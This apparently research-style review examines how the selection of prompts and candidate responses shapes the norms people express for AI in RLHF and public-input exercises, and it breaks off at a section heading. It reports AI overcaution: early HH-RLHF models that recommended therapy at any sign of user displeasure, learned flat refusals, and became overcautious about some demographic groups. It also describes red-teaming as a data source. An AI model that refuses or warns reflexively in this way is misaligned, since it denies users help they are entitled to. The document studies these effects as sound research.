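# How the Choice of Examples Shapes the Norms People Express for AI

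## How people are asked to judge AI behaviour, and where examples enter

Norm elicitation means getting people to say how an AI system ought to behave. AI developers use it to decide what to train their systems to do, and researchers use it to find out what the public wants. They can ask participants directly whether a chatbot should, for example, add warnings to its answers. More often, they show participants a prompt (something a user might type) with one or more possible chatbot responses, and ask which response is better or how good each one is. Each prompt with its responses is called an example, or stimulus, and all the examples in a study make up its stimulus set.

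The choice of examples can change the norms people express. For instance, a developer who wants to know when a chatbot should warn its user could show people questions about cooking pasta, questions about mixing medicines, or some of each. Each set may give the developer a different impression of what the same people want.

### From a judgement to a model's behaviour

Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. That alone does not make a usable assistant, so developers add further training, much of which has drawn on human judgements. The route from a judgement to the model's behaviour usually runs like this:

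1. Someone chooses a set of prompts.
2. One or more models write several candidate responses to each prompt.
3. People rate the responses or rank them.
4. The developer turns the ratings or rankings into training data, or into written rules.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a simple example from the PRISM dataset. A participant asks who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The participant prefers the longer answer. A preference dataset contains many such records, each with a prompt, its candidate responses and a human choice.

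In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training on these records, the developer first builds a reward model. This is a second model that gives each response a number, and the developer adjusts it until the responses people preferred tend to get the higher numbers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores r to the choices as follows, for a prompt x and two responses A and B:

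P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 50%. If A leads by two points, it is about 88%. Liu and colleagues point out that only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves every prediction the same. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the alternatives shown.

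The developer then has the language model answer many prompts, scores its answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to raise the average score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Either way, examples enter at more than one point. The prompts and candidate responses determine what people judge, and the mix of prompts in training determines how much each kind of prompt counts toward the average.

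Judgements can also reach a model through written rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise it with public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI had chosen the prompts beforehand, looking for situations where the ideal behaviour may be a matter of opinion. Each prompt came with four candidate responses. Three were meant to span realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking. They also scored and wrote rubric items, which are written criteria for what a response should do or avoid. A researcher and, separately, an AI model then drafted changes to the Model Spec where participants' rankings departed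 from it, and the drafts went to internal review.

Developers can use rules of this kind to train models. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model takes the participant's place, reading a written principle and picking whichever of two responses fits it better. According to Lambert, one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more in 2026, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a model can apply a rule drawn from a modest number of human judgements to a very large number of comparisons that no person sees.

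### Norms and preferences

A preference, in the narrow sense, is a liking for one particular answer over another. A norm is a view about how an AI system ought to behave in a kind of situation. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, describe norms as both guides to action and pictures of how things could or should be. A person's preferences can conflict with their norms. For example, someone who finds warnings tiresome and would always pick the answer without one may still think a chatbot ought to warn a stranger who asks about combining two medicines.

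Participants in RLHF provide something closer to a norm than the word "preference" suggests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that their choices are judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". The developer asks which response is more helpful or less harmful, and participants apply that standard whether or not they would want the answer for themselves. On this account, the developer wants to learn the standard, and the choices are evidence about it. The same paper warns that judgements made in one context are unlikely to generalise to others.

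A single choice fits many norms. The participant who preferred the Ramaphosa answer may have held that a chatbot should be accurate, that it should admit when its information may be out of date, or that it should answer in full sentences. The record does not show which, so researchers would need either to ask for reasons or to use further examples that distinguish these norms, such as a choice between an accurate answer with no caveat and an inaccurate one with a caveat.

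One way to ask people about AI behaviour is through rubric items. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that grew out of the same OpenAI exercise. Participants first ranked four responses, then rated six criteria on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The criteria read much more like norms. For a question about universal basic income, one is to give arguments on both sides and another is to include evidence from real pilot schemes. But each criterion belongs to one prompt, and someone still has to decide how widely it applies. In its account of the public-input exercise, OpenAI writes that this step "is not an exact science".

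### Where the examples come from

Examples come from four main sources.

- **Model-generated.** A language model writes the prompts, often by varying a few seed examples, and usually the candidate responses as well. This is cheap and quick, but the examples can only be as varied as what the model produces.
- **Red-teamed.** People, or another model, deliberately try to make a model respond badly, and the successful attempts become examples. A set built this way is full of trouble by design.
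- **Curated.** Researchers pick examples from a larger stock, such as users' real requests or existing datasets, or write them to illustrate a particular issue. The set then reflects their idea of what matters.
- **Participant-written.** The people who judge the responses also write the prompts. They can raise matters that no researcher thought of, though only those that occur to them at the time.

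Studies often combine these sources. In OpenAI's exercise, for example, a model generated the prompts and the company selected them. In nearly every study, a model writes the candidate responses, whoever wrote the prompt.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell how a developer selected its prompts. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families and judged prompt selection under-documented, given how much it affects what the data cover. OpenAI is fairly open about this effect, and lists among the limitations of its exercise that the prompts it selected "shaped the feedback".

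### Coverage, weighting and context

There are three ways in which the choice of examples can affect the norms that come out.

**Coverage.** A norm may never come up because no example raises it. If no prompt in the set involves a child, nobody will say how a chatbot ought to talk to children, however strongly they feel about it. Likewise, if all the candidate responses to a question about grief offer advice, a participant who thinks the chatbot should simply listen cannot choose that. Some gaps are inevitable, because the target population of cases (the full range of situations that the norms should govern) is far larger than any stimulus set. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about training, which can never cover every situation that arises in real use.

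**Weighting.** An average over examples reflects the mix of examples. Let s stand for a kind of case, p(s) for the share of examples that are of that kind, and j(s) for the share of people who want a given behaviour there. Then the overall figure is

average support = Σ p(s) × j(s), summed over all kinds of case s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people want a warning in everyday requests and 90% want one in risky requests. If 95% of the examples are everyday requests and 5% are risky, average support for a warning is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%. If half the examples are risky, it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%. The majority shifts from against warnings to in favour of them, even though nobody has changed their judgement of either kind of request. With these numbers, the shift happens once risky requests make up about 43% of the set.

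Both figures are correct. If 95% of real requests are everyday ones, 23.5% is the average support for warnings across real use. But both averages hide the norm that these imaginary people mostly share, which is to warn when a request is risky and not otherwise. Reporting the two kinds of case separately shows this norm under either mix.

A similar problem arises in training, because the developer tries to raise a score averaged over prompts. When the model cannot tell risky cases from everyday ones, or when doing better on one kind means doing worse on the other, the more common kind has more influence on what the model learns. In principle, a sufficiently flexible model could learn to warn in risky cases and stay quiet in everyday ones, whatever the mix, if it saw enough of both.

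Developers set the mix of prompts themselves. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of language models, the developers say they decided early to cap prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, at 35% of the prompts for preference training. They also tested how preference pairs from different domains affected the model's performance. These are reasonable engineering choices, but the resulting proportions don't show how often people make each kind of request.

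**Context.** Someone's judgement of one case may shift because of the other cases around it. A warning on a question about kitchen knives might look fussy after ten questions about recipes, and sensible after ten questions about weapons. Judgements of the candidate responses could shift in the same way, so that a blunt answer seems acceptable beside a rude one and cold beside a kind one. In the formula, weighting changes only p(s), whereas context changes j(s), which makes context harder to correct. A researcher who knows the real proportions of cases can recalculate a badly weighted average, but that can't recover how people would have judged the same cases alongside different ones.

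Lambert notes that reward models normally treat each choice as independent, although people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more radically that in many domains people have no preference until somebody asks them. If so, the examples would help produce the norm rather than distort one that was already there.

### Four views and two factual questions

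People who design these exercises disagree about what participants should see, and their positions fall roughly into four views:

- Examples should match real use, in kind and in proportion, because real use is what the norms will govern.
- Examples should come disproportionately from contested and red-teamed cases, because ordinary requests reveal little about where people draw the line.
- The range of candidate responses should be wider, because people cannot choose a behaviour that none of the responses shows.
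- People should state principles directly, because a principle does not depend on which cases somebody happened to pick.

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much a rare but dangerous request should count against a thousand harmless ones, but two parts of it are factual.

One question is whether surrounding examples change people's judgements, and by how much. If the effect is small, a developer can fill a study with red-teamed cases and correct the proportions afterwards. If the effect is large, judgements from such a study may not hold for ordinary use at all, and there is a stronger case for choosing examples that match real use.

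The other question is how far judgements carry over to examples that nobody was shown. If they carry over well, judgements on a small set of hard cases could settle many easy ones, and gaps in coverage would do limited harm. Otherwise, every important kind of situation needs its own examples. Stated principles would need a similar test, since people may not stand by them once they see the cases they apply to.

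## The case for examples that match real use

The argument for showing people examples that match real chatbot use is the same as the argument for representative samples in polling. A pollster who wants to know what British adults think can't survey only Londoners. Similarly, a developer who wants norms for everything users type can't show participants only the prompts that looked interesting. Researchers usually choose their participants much more carefully than they choose the situations they ask about.

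### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should draw the situations in a study from the population of situations that their conclusions are about. He called this representative design. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, writes that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, illustrates the usual failure with research on how well people judge each other's traits. Psychologists would recruit between fifty and several hundred people to do the judging, but often only one person to be judged. They then drew conclusions about how well people judge others in general, which Brunswik called a double standard.

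A study of AI norms can go wrong in the same way. Suppose support for some behaviour varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If a researcher draws 20 prompts at random, the average has a standard error of 25/√20, or about 5.6 points, from the choice of prompts alone, however many people judge them. If the researcher picks the prompts by hand, this formula doesn't apply, and the error could be much larger.

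Brunswik tried to follow his own advice in a 1944 study, described in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004). An experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks. In 180 situations, chosen at random moments, the experimenter stopped her, asked her to estimate the size of an object in view, and then measured it. Brunswik admitted that the sample might not be perfectly representative of life, but Hoffrage and Hertwig report that he thought it more representative than any laboratory design could be. A modern equivalent would interrupt chatbot users at random moments and ask how the chatbot should have answered.

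In research on overconfidence, the choice of examples made a large difference to results. Participants in these studies answer questions such as which of two cities is larger, and say how sure they are. On questions that researchers had selected, people were right 52.9% of the time but 66.7% confident on average. On pairs of German cities drawn at random, they were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident, so the overconfidence disappeared. Dhami and colleagues favour the explanation that question writers had picked too many pairs in which the usual clues mislead.

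Those questions have correct answers, though, unlike questions about norms. A closer parallel is a 1975 study of bail, which Dhami and colleagues also describe. Ebbesen and Konecni gave 18 San Diego judges hypothetical cases built from four facts about a defendant, and observed five of the judges setting bail in 105 real cases. Three of the facts had a significant effect on bail in the hypothetical cases, but only one did in court. A courtroom differs from a questionnaire in many other ways, so the unrealistic mix of cases may not fully explain the difference. Dhami and colleagues list nine comparisons of this kind. Six found some difference between realistic and unrealistic cases and three found none, which is a reason to check whether unrealistic examples change people's answers rather than assume they do.

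### Trolley problems

Moral psychologists have had a similar argument about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and the participant must say whether to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge. Philosophers invented these cases to test principles, and psychologists later used them in experiments. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted at least 136 papers in the behavioural sciences since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported original studies.

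Bauman and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that the results generalise, and ran a small study on each.

- **Trolley problems are funny.** Of 84 undergraduates who each read one version, 63% of those with the footbridge and 33% of those with the switch found at least a little humour in it. People who are amused may not be taking the moral question seriously.
- **They are unlike the moral situations people meet.** On a seven-point scale of realism, 223 online participants gave the footbridge 3.5 and the switch 3.9. Short scenarios about gay marriage and abortion scored 6.4 and 6.5.
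- **They may not engage the usual psychological processes.** People with strong moral convictions on an issue tend to feel uncomfortable around those who disagree. Among 48 participants, this link appeared only in those who found the trolley scenarios relatively realistic.

These demonstrations are modest, especially the last. They suggest that people approach trolley problems in an odd frame of mind, but they don't show that people reach different verdicts as a result. The best evidence on verdicts comes from earlier experiments by Greene and others, which Bauman and colleagues cite. Greene's team excluded participants who said they could not take the scenario seriously. In two studies, doubts about whether the action would work as described still affected the remaining participants' choices.

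Bauman and colleagues object only to the setting of trolley problems. They suggest keeping the trade-off but moving it to places where people really face it, such as product safety, layoffs or scarce medical resources. The same advice suits AI. A developer who wants to know when a chatbot should stop helping a user for the sake of others could ask about someone who mentions having driven home drunk, which presumably comes up in real use. Participants may treat a more exciting example, such as a user who has hidden a bomb under a city, as they would a film plot.

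### Cases built from random attributes

Survey researchers write cases more systematically. A vignette is a short description of a hypothetical situation, person or object that respondents judge. In a factorial survey, the researcher lists the attributes of the case and varies them experimentally, often by picking the level of each at random. A conjoint experiment, whose name comes from marketing, usually asks respondents to choose between two such descriptions. Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022), in *Vignette Analysis*, note that the two methods have the same basic structure.

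In everyday use, attributes are correlated. Medical questions may also tend to be the anxious ones, so a researcher who sees that people want a gentle answer can't tell whether the subject or the anxiety is responsible. Varying the attributes at random separates their effects, but it does so by creating combinations that hardly ever occur, which is why Brunswik disliked it.

The usual summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over all the others. Let s stand for one combination of the other attributes and p(s) for how often it appears. Let Y(1, s) be the share of people who choose a profile that has the feature of interest, and Y(0, s) the share who choose it without the feature, everything else being equal. Then

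AMCE = Σ p(s) × [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)], summed over all combinations s

The researcher chooses p(s) in this formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that starting with a clarifying question makes a chatbot response 20 points more likely to win when the request is ambiguous and 10 points less likely to win when the request is clear. If half the requests in the experiment are ambiguous, the AMCE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = +5 points, and people seem to like clarifying questions. If only 10% of real requests are ambiguous, the figure for real use is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7 points, and people seem to dislike them. The difference between the two figures depends on how far the experiment's mix is from the real one and how much the effect varies from case to case. If clarifying questions lowered the chance of winning by 10 points in every case, any mix would give −10.

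de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed the conjoint studies that political science journals published from 2014 to 2018. In 88% of the articles, every level of every attribute had the same chance of appearing. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the distribution in the main text.

De la Cuesta and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Ono and Burden to see whether more realistic profiles would change the results. In the experiment, 1,583 respondents each saw ten pairs of imaginary political candidates, described by 13 attributes, and chose one from each pair. Every value of an attribute was equally likely, so two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Among 296 real Republican legislators, one counted as pro-choice and two as neutral. De la Cuesta and colleagues recalculated the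 effect of being a woman, using the characteristics of members of the 115th US Congress.

| Mix of attributes, candidates for Congress | Effect of being a woman, in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform, as in the original experiment | −0.09 (−1.71 to 1.48) |
| Like real Republican legislators | −1.98 (−3.54 to −0.42) |
| Like real Democratic legislators | +5.69 (4.13 to 7.25) |

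Ono and Burden had concluded that voters discriminate against women who run for president but not against women who run for Congress. When the mix of candidates is realistic, Republican women running for Congress are at a disadvantage, while Democratic women have a sizeable advantage. The original estimate for presidential candidates, −2.42 points, barely changed because the effect of gender there depended little on the other attributes. The unrealistic mix had hidden the main result for Congress, and nobody could have told from the design alone which half of the experiment it would affect.

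The two lower rows of the table come from a simulation. The original data contained few realistic candidates, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to those data and simulated an experiment with a more realistic mix. The simulated experiment illustrates their design-based remedy, the first of two, which is to choose realistic probabilities before collecting any data.

- Researchers who know how often each whole combination occurs can draw profiles in those proportions.
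- Those who know only how common each level is can draw every attribute separately at its real frequency. This works if there are no interactions among three or more attributes.
- Those who care mainly about one attribute can give its levels equal odds, which often makes the estimate more precise, and keep everything else realistic.

The model-based remedy is for data that have already been collected. The researcher fits a regression in which every pair of attributes can interact, then averages the estimated effects, weighting them by real-world frequencies. This method assumes that attributes don't interact in groups of three or more, and it is less precise than the design-based one. For candidates of both kinds who resembled Republican legislators, the design-based estimate was −2.20 points, with an interval from −3.30 to −1.10. The model-based estimate was −2.87, with an interval from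 −6.39 to 0.63, which includes zero.

Neither remedy deals with context, because both assume that a respondent's answer to one pair doesn't depend on earlier pairs. Both also require data on the real frequencies, which for AI means finding out what people ask.

### When participants choose the subject

One way to find out is to let participants write the prompts. PRISM, the source of the earlier example about the South African president, is the best-known dataset built like this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023, and collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. They asked each participant for six conversations, two of each type:

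- **Unguided:** talk to the model about anything.
- **Values-guided:** talk about something important to you, or that represents your values.
- **Controversy-guided:** talk about something on which people in your community, culture or country would disagree.

Up to four models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

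A one-sentence instruction greatly changed what people discussed. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts into 22 topics. When asked to discuss something controversial, people were more likely to raise abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict, or gender and LGBTQ+ identity. When asked to discuss their values, they were more likely to raise relationships, religion or job searches, and when given no guidance, recipes, travel or popular culture. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the type of conversation.

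The ratings also changed with the type of conversation. Kirk and colleagues took participants who had equal numbers of each type and ranked the models by how often each beat the others. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did very well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite trend. A developer who used the ratings to decide which model to imitate could have chosen differently depending on which conversations it had collected. OpenAI's GPT models also did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include Chatbot Arena's more practical prompts and differences in the people and their incentives.

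Refusals may explain part of this. Kirk and colleagues found that an answer lost points if it declined to engage, and lost fewer if it said that an AI has no personal opinions. Such answers are presumably more common in conversations about abortion than in ones about pasta. But these features and the answers' formatting together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

PRISM is good evidence that subject matter affects which model people prefer, but weaker evidence about norms. A higher rating for a model that takes sides on abortion could mean that people think chatbots ought to take sides, or only that they enjoyed the answer. Participants also picked their own topics within each type, so the comparison is not a controlled test of topic. The models date from 2023 and had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the particular rankings are out of date.

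The unguided conversations are not a sample of real use either. In the survey, participants most often reported using language models for research overviews (49%), followed by professional work (37%). The topics that distinguished their unguided conversations were lighter. People who are told they can talk about anything in a paid study don't necessarily bring the tasks they normally use a model for.

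### Preference data and usage logs

Logs of real conversations avoid this problem. WildChat, the best-known collection, comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares it with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected from Chatbot Arena, a site people visit to test models. WildChat's conversations are longer and contain more complex instructions, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. According to the paper, WildChat is closer to what users need. So a preference dataset can differ from everyday use even when members of the public wrote every prompt, because they wrote them for another purpose.

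Preference datasets also differ considerably in content. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of why chatbots tell users what they want to hear, compares three of them. HH-RLHF consists mainly of factual matters, while Community Alignment contains relatively more about morals, relationships, and how users see themselves. These two datasets can't both match the mix of topics in real use.

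A model can perform worse when its training prompts don't match the prompts it will be used on. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares training on two preference datasets produced with the same language model, one from LMSYS prompts and one from synthetic prompts. On new LMSYS prompts, training on the LMSYS data gave a higher average reward and a higher win rate. This result is expected and doesn't show whether LMSYS is the right target, but it does mean that a developer who has settled on a target gains something by matching it.

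Many datasets advertise that their prompts come from real users, but this doesn't show that the prompts are representative of real use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examines how benchmarks support their claims to realism, and several rely on where their prompts came from. One of them, WildBench, has 1,024 challenging tasks that its makers selected from over a million logged conversations. The tasks are real, but a set of hard tasks doesn't reflect the mix of tasks in ordinary use.

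Even with an unfiltered log, researchers must choose what to sample. If they draw prompts at random, someone who sends 500 a week has 500 times the influence of someone who sends one. Drawing users or conversations instead would each give a different mix. This difficulty is old; Dhami and colleagues report that Brunswik conceded he had never precisely defined the population of situations behind his 1944 study. A log can't settle whether a norm should serve the average request or the average person, so the developer has to decide.

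Logs can supply judgements as well as prompts. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) presents a benchmark built from users' follow-up messages, which often reveal what they had expected. This comes close to Brunswik's ideal, since people are reacting to a real case of their own as it happens. But only some users comment, and those who do mostly say what they want for themselves, so researchers still have to ask users what they think a chatbot owes to other people.

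### Rare but grave cases

One objection is that a sample matching real use contains almost nothing dangerous. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) searched WildChat for questions about security and privacy. Of the 1.7 million prompts left after filtering, 14,727 (just under 0.9%) were about these topics. A participant who judged 20 prompts drawn at random from that pool would have about an 84% chance of seeing none about either topic.

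That is a whole subject area, much of it presumably harmless. If 1,000 people each judged 20 different prompts, a situation that arises once in 100,000 prompts would have only about an 18% chance of appearing in the study at all. Filtering can make serious cases even less likely to appear. The security researchers, like many who work with logs, excluded conversations flagged as toxic, which may well include some of the gravest cases.

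Defenders of representative examples have a fairly good reply. As Dhami and colleagues explain, Brunswik warned against using too many improbable cases and against using cases that don't exist. A rare request from a real user has only the first problem, and researchers can correct for it by deliberately including more such requests and then weighting them by their actual frequency in any average. Brunswik accepted stratified sampling as a second-best method. Another psychologist, Björkman, proposed in 1969 that samples should lean towards whatever matters most for functioning in the real world. On this view, a developer should ask about dangerous requests but take them from logs where possible, in the users' own words.

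Defenders can also argue that if a developer elicits norms only on dangerous prompts and applies them everywhere, the AI may give needless warnings and refusals across the other 99% of use. Each would be a small annoyance, but there would be a great many of them.

Adding dangerous cases on purpose, though, means the examples no longer match the exact proportions of real use. It also brings back the problem of context, since the extra cases may change how people judge the ordinary ones. Each case should still be realistic, of a kind that users actually bring.

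### Use depends on what models already do

The other objection is that a model's existing policies affect what people ask it, and therefore what its logs contain. If a chatbot refuses all legal questions, its users will soon stop asking them. Next year's logs will then contain few legal questions, so participants who judge a sample of those logs will rarely get the chance to say that the chatbot should answer them.

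Existing logs give some reason to worry. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that WildChat conversations are mostly neutral on value-laden topics. Users may not have wanted to argue about these topics, or the models may have steered away from them. We can't tell which from the stance labels, because they cover whole conversations. PRISM's participants had plenty to say about abortion when invited to discuss it, but they might not have raised it unprompted.

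Conversation logs also become outdated. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the million conversations in WildChat date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who opted in through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The security researchers discarded WildChat's responses because the models that produced them were outdated, but they kept the prompts, which people had written with those same models in mind.

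The reply is that representative design requires cases to represent the conditions to which the conclusions will apply, and these need not be present conditions. Hammond expressly includes "what if" situations. De la Cuesta and colleagues show how this can work when there is no natural population to copy. They re-analysed an experiment by Peterson on how much voters favour candidates of their own party. Belonging to the voter's party had an effect of about 62 points when every other fact about a candidate appeared 20% of the time, and about 38 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Together, the two mixes show how much the effect of party depends on what else voters know, though neither describes a particular election.

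A developer could do the same with requests, estimating support for a norm under today's mix and again under a mix with far more legal and medical questions. If the norm wins under both, the developer doesn't need to predict how use will change. If it wins under only one, the developer learns that people want different things in different kinds of cases. This still requires some examples of every kind, and somebody has to write the requests that users have given up making or never thought to make, because logs can't provide them.

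## The case for contested and red-teamed examples

Many researchers who write their own examples deliberately make them hard. Almost everyone gives the same answer to an easy case, so researchers learn little by asking about it. Contested cases show where people draw the line.

### What a borderline case reveals

Suppose we could score the danger of every request from 0 to 100, and each person wants a chatbot to refuse anything above their own threshold. People with thresholds of 44 and 52 will both want it to answer a request that scores 5 and refuse one that scores 95, so a researcher could show them a hundred such requests without discovering that they differ. If the researcher knows that a participant's threshold is between 40 and 60, asking about a request that scores 50 halves that range, and two more well-chosen questions narrow it to 2.5 points.

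Information theory offers a more general version of this argument. If a share p of people answer yes to a question, the most that one person's answer can tell us, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

One answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most 1 bit of information when people split evenly, and at most about 0.14 bits when 98% of them agree. An answer to the evenly split question can therefore provide about seven times as much information. It may provide less, because people who misunderstand a question and answer at random also split evenly, and their answers provide no information about norms.

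Hard cases can also distinguish two norms that usually lead to the same answer. Suppose one person thinks a chatbot should never discuss dangerous doses of a medicine, and another thinks it should unless the user seems to want to hurt somebody. They agree that the chatbot should share a pasta recipe and that it shouldn't help a poisoner, but they disagree about a nurse who asks how much paracetamol is too much. If a study leaves out cases like the nurse's, the two people will seem to hold the same view.

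Red-teamed examples are not always borderline, since people may all agree that the model behaved badly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue that safety datasets have too many clear extremes and too few cases in between. To build a more useful set, they had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 prompts at eleven levels of harm, from benign to unambiguously harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of these versions, aiming for 64% from the three middle levels and only 2% from the two ends. One hundred people rated how harmful each of the 150 was.

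People disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the scale to fairly near the top, which supports the basic claim. But the correlation between the intended level of harm and people's ratings was 0.59, so a language model's borderline prompts are only a rough guide to what people find borderline. Participants also rated only the prompts, and two people who find a question equally worrying may still disagree about whether a chatbot should answer it.

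### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an early and influential dataset, combines ordinary and red-teamed requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how the researchers built it. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task that involved text and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something harmful, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. They let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, but about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data.

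A reward model trained mainly on one of the two kinds of data did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it tended to favour the response people had judged worse. Training on both kinds worked much better, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. This is good evidence that training data should include hard cases but not consist only of them.

Even with both kinds of data, some early versions of the chatbot were so cautious that they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues give two reasons. First, a flat refusal is enough to score well on red-teamed prompts, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. Second, crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful response, which made their conversations steadily worse, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of a very good reply to a harmful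 request. The researchers had hoped the chatbot would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have people choose the better response instead.

An outside audit later found that the harmlessness data contained little good behaviour. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations and classified the responses that counted as the more harmless of each pair.

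- In 11.8%, the model refused on safety grounds or explained why the subject was harmful.
- In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- In 43.7%, the response was harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

So in most of these comparisons, people had no chance to choose the kind of response that the developers wanted.

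The audit also found that the two kinds of data shared almost no subjects. The helpfulness conversations covered cooking, history and holidays, while the red-teamed ones covered digital piracy and alcohol and contained many slurs. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teamed data, so a model could learn to treat the mention of a religion as a warning sign. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained small, older models on the collection, the models became more overcautious about some demographic groups than others.

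Anthropic soon changed its method. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human judgements for helpfulness but used a model's judgements for harmlessness. Other developers continued to use the original data, and Chehbouni and colleagues count more than 200 models trained on it.

### Many judgements of the same conversation

Most labelling projects ask only three to five people about each conversation, which is too few to tell a 60–40 split from a consensus. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per conversation for two samples drawn from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable or unsafe. In the larger sample, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. In the smaller one, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings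 of the 104 who seemed to take the task seriously.

For the smaller sample, Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label each conversation. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases (30% of all the conversations), the experts called the conversation unsafe and most raters called it safe. A chatbot trained directly on the experts' labels would have become stricter than most of these raters wanted. But the researchers had drawn equal numbers of conversations with safe and unsafe labels, so the 34% doesn't estimate how often experts and the public would disagree about ordinary use.

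The dataset also shows how groups can differ on hard cases. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user alludes to lynching and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. 70% of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. With only three raters, the result would probably have been a simple majority label with no sign of this difference.

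Homan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to ratings from both samples. As conversations went from benign to extreme, the estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call them unsafe rose from 20% to 53%. For White raters, the difference was 11 points. There were only ten Indigenous raters, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a study that used only benign conversations could not have found such a pattern.

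Telling people to be adversarial does not guarantee hard examples. Aroyo and colleagues report that experts rated more than 40% of the 350 conversations benign, mostly banter. Homan and colleagues report a lower share across both samples, 23% (153 of the 656 conversations with a severity rating). *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the larger sample to test whether language models can simulate human judgements, gives an example in which the user says little except that they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it.

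Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. A researcher who selects examples only because people disagreed about them will collect some badly written questions along with important moral disputes.

### From red-teamed conversations to rules

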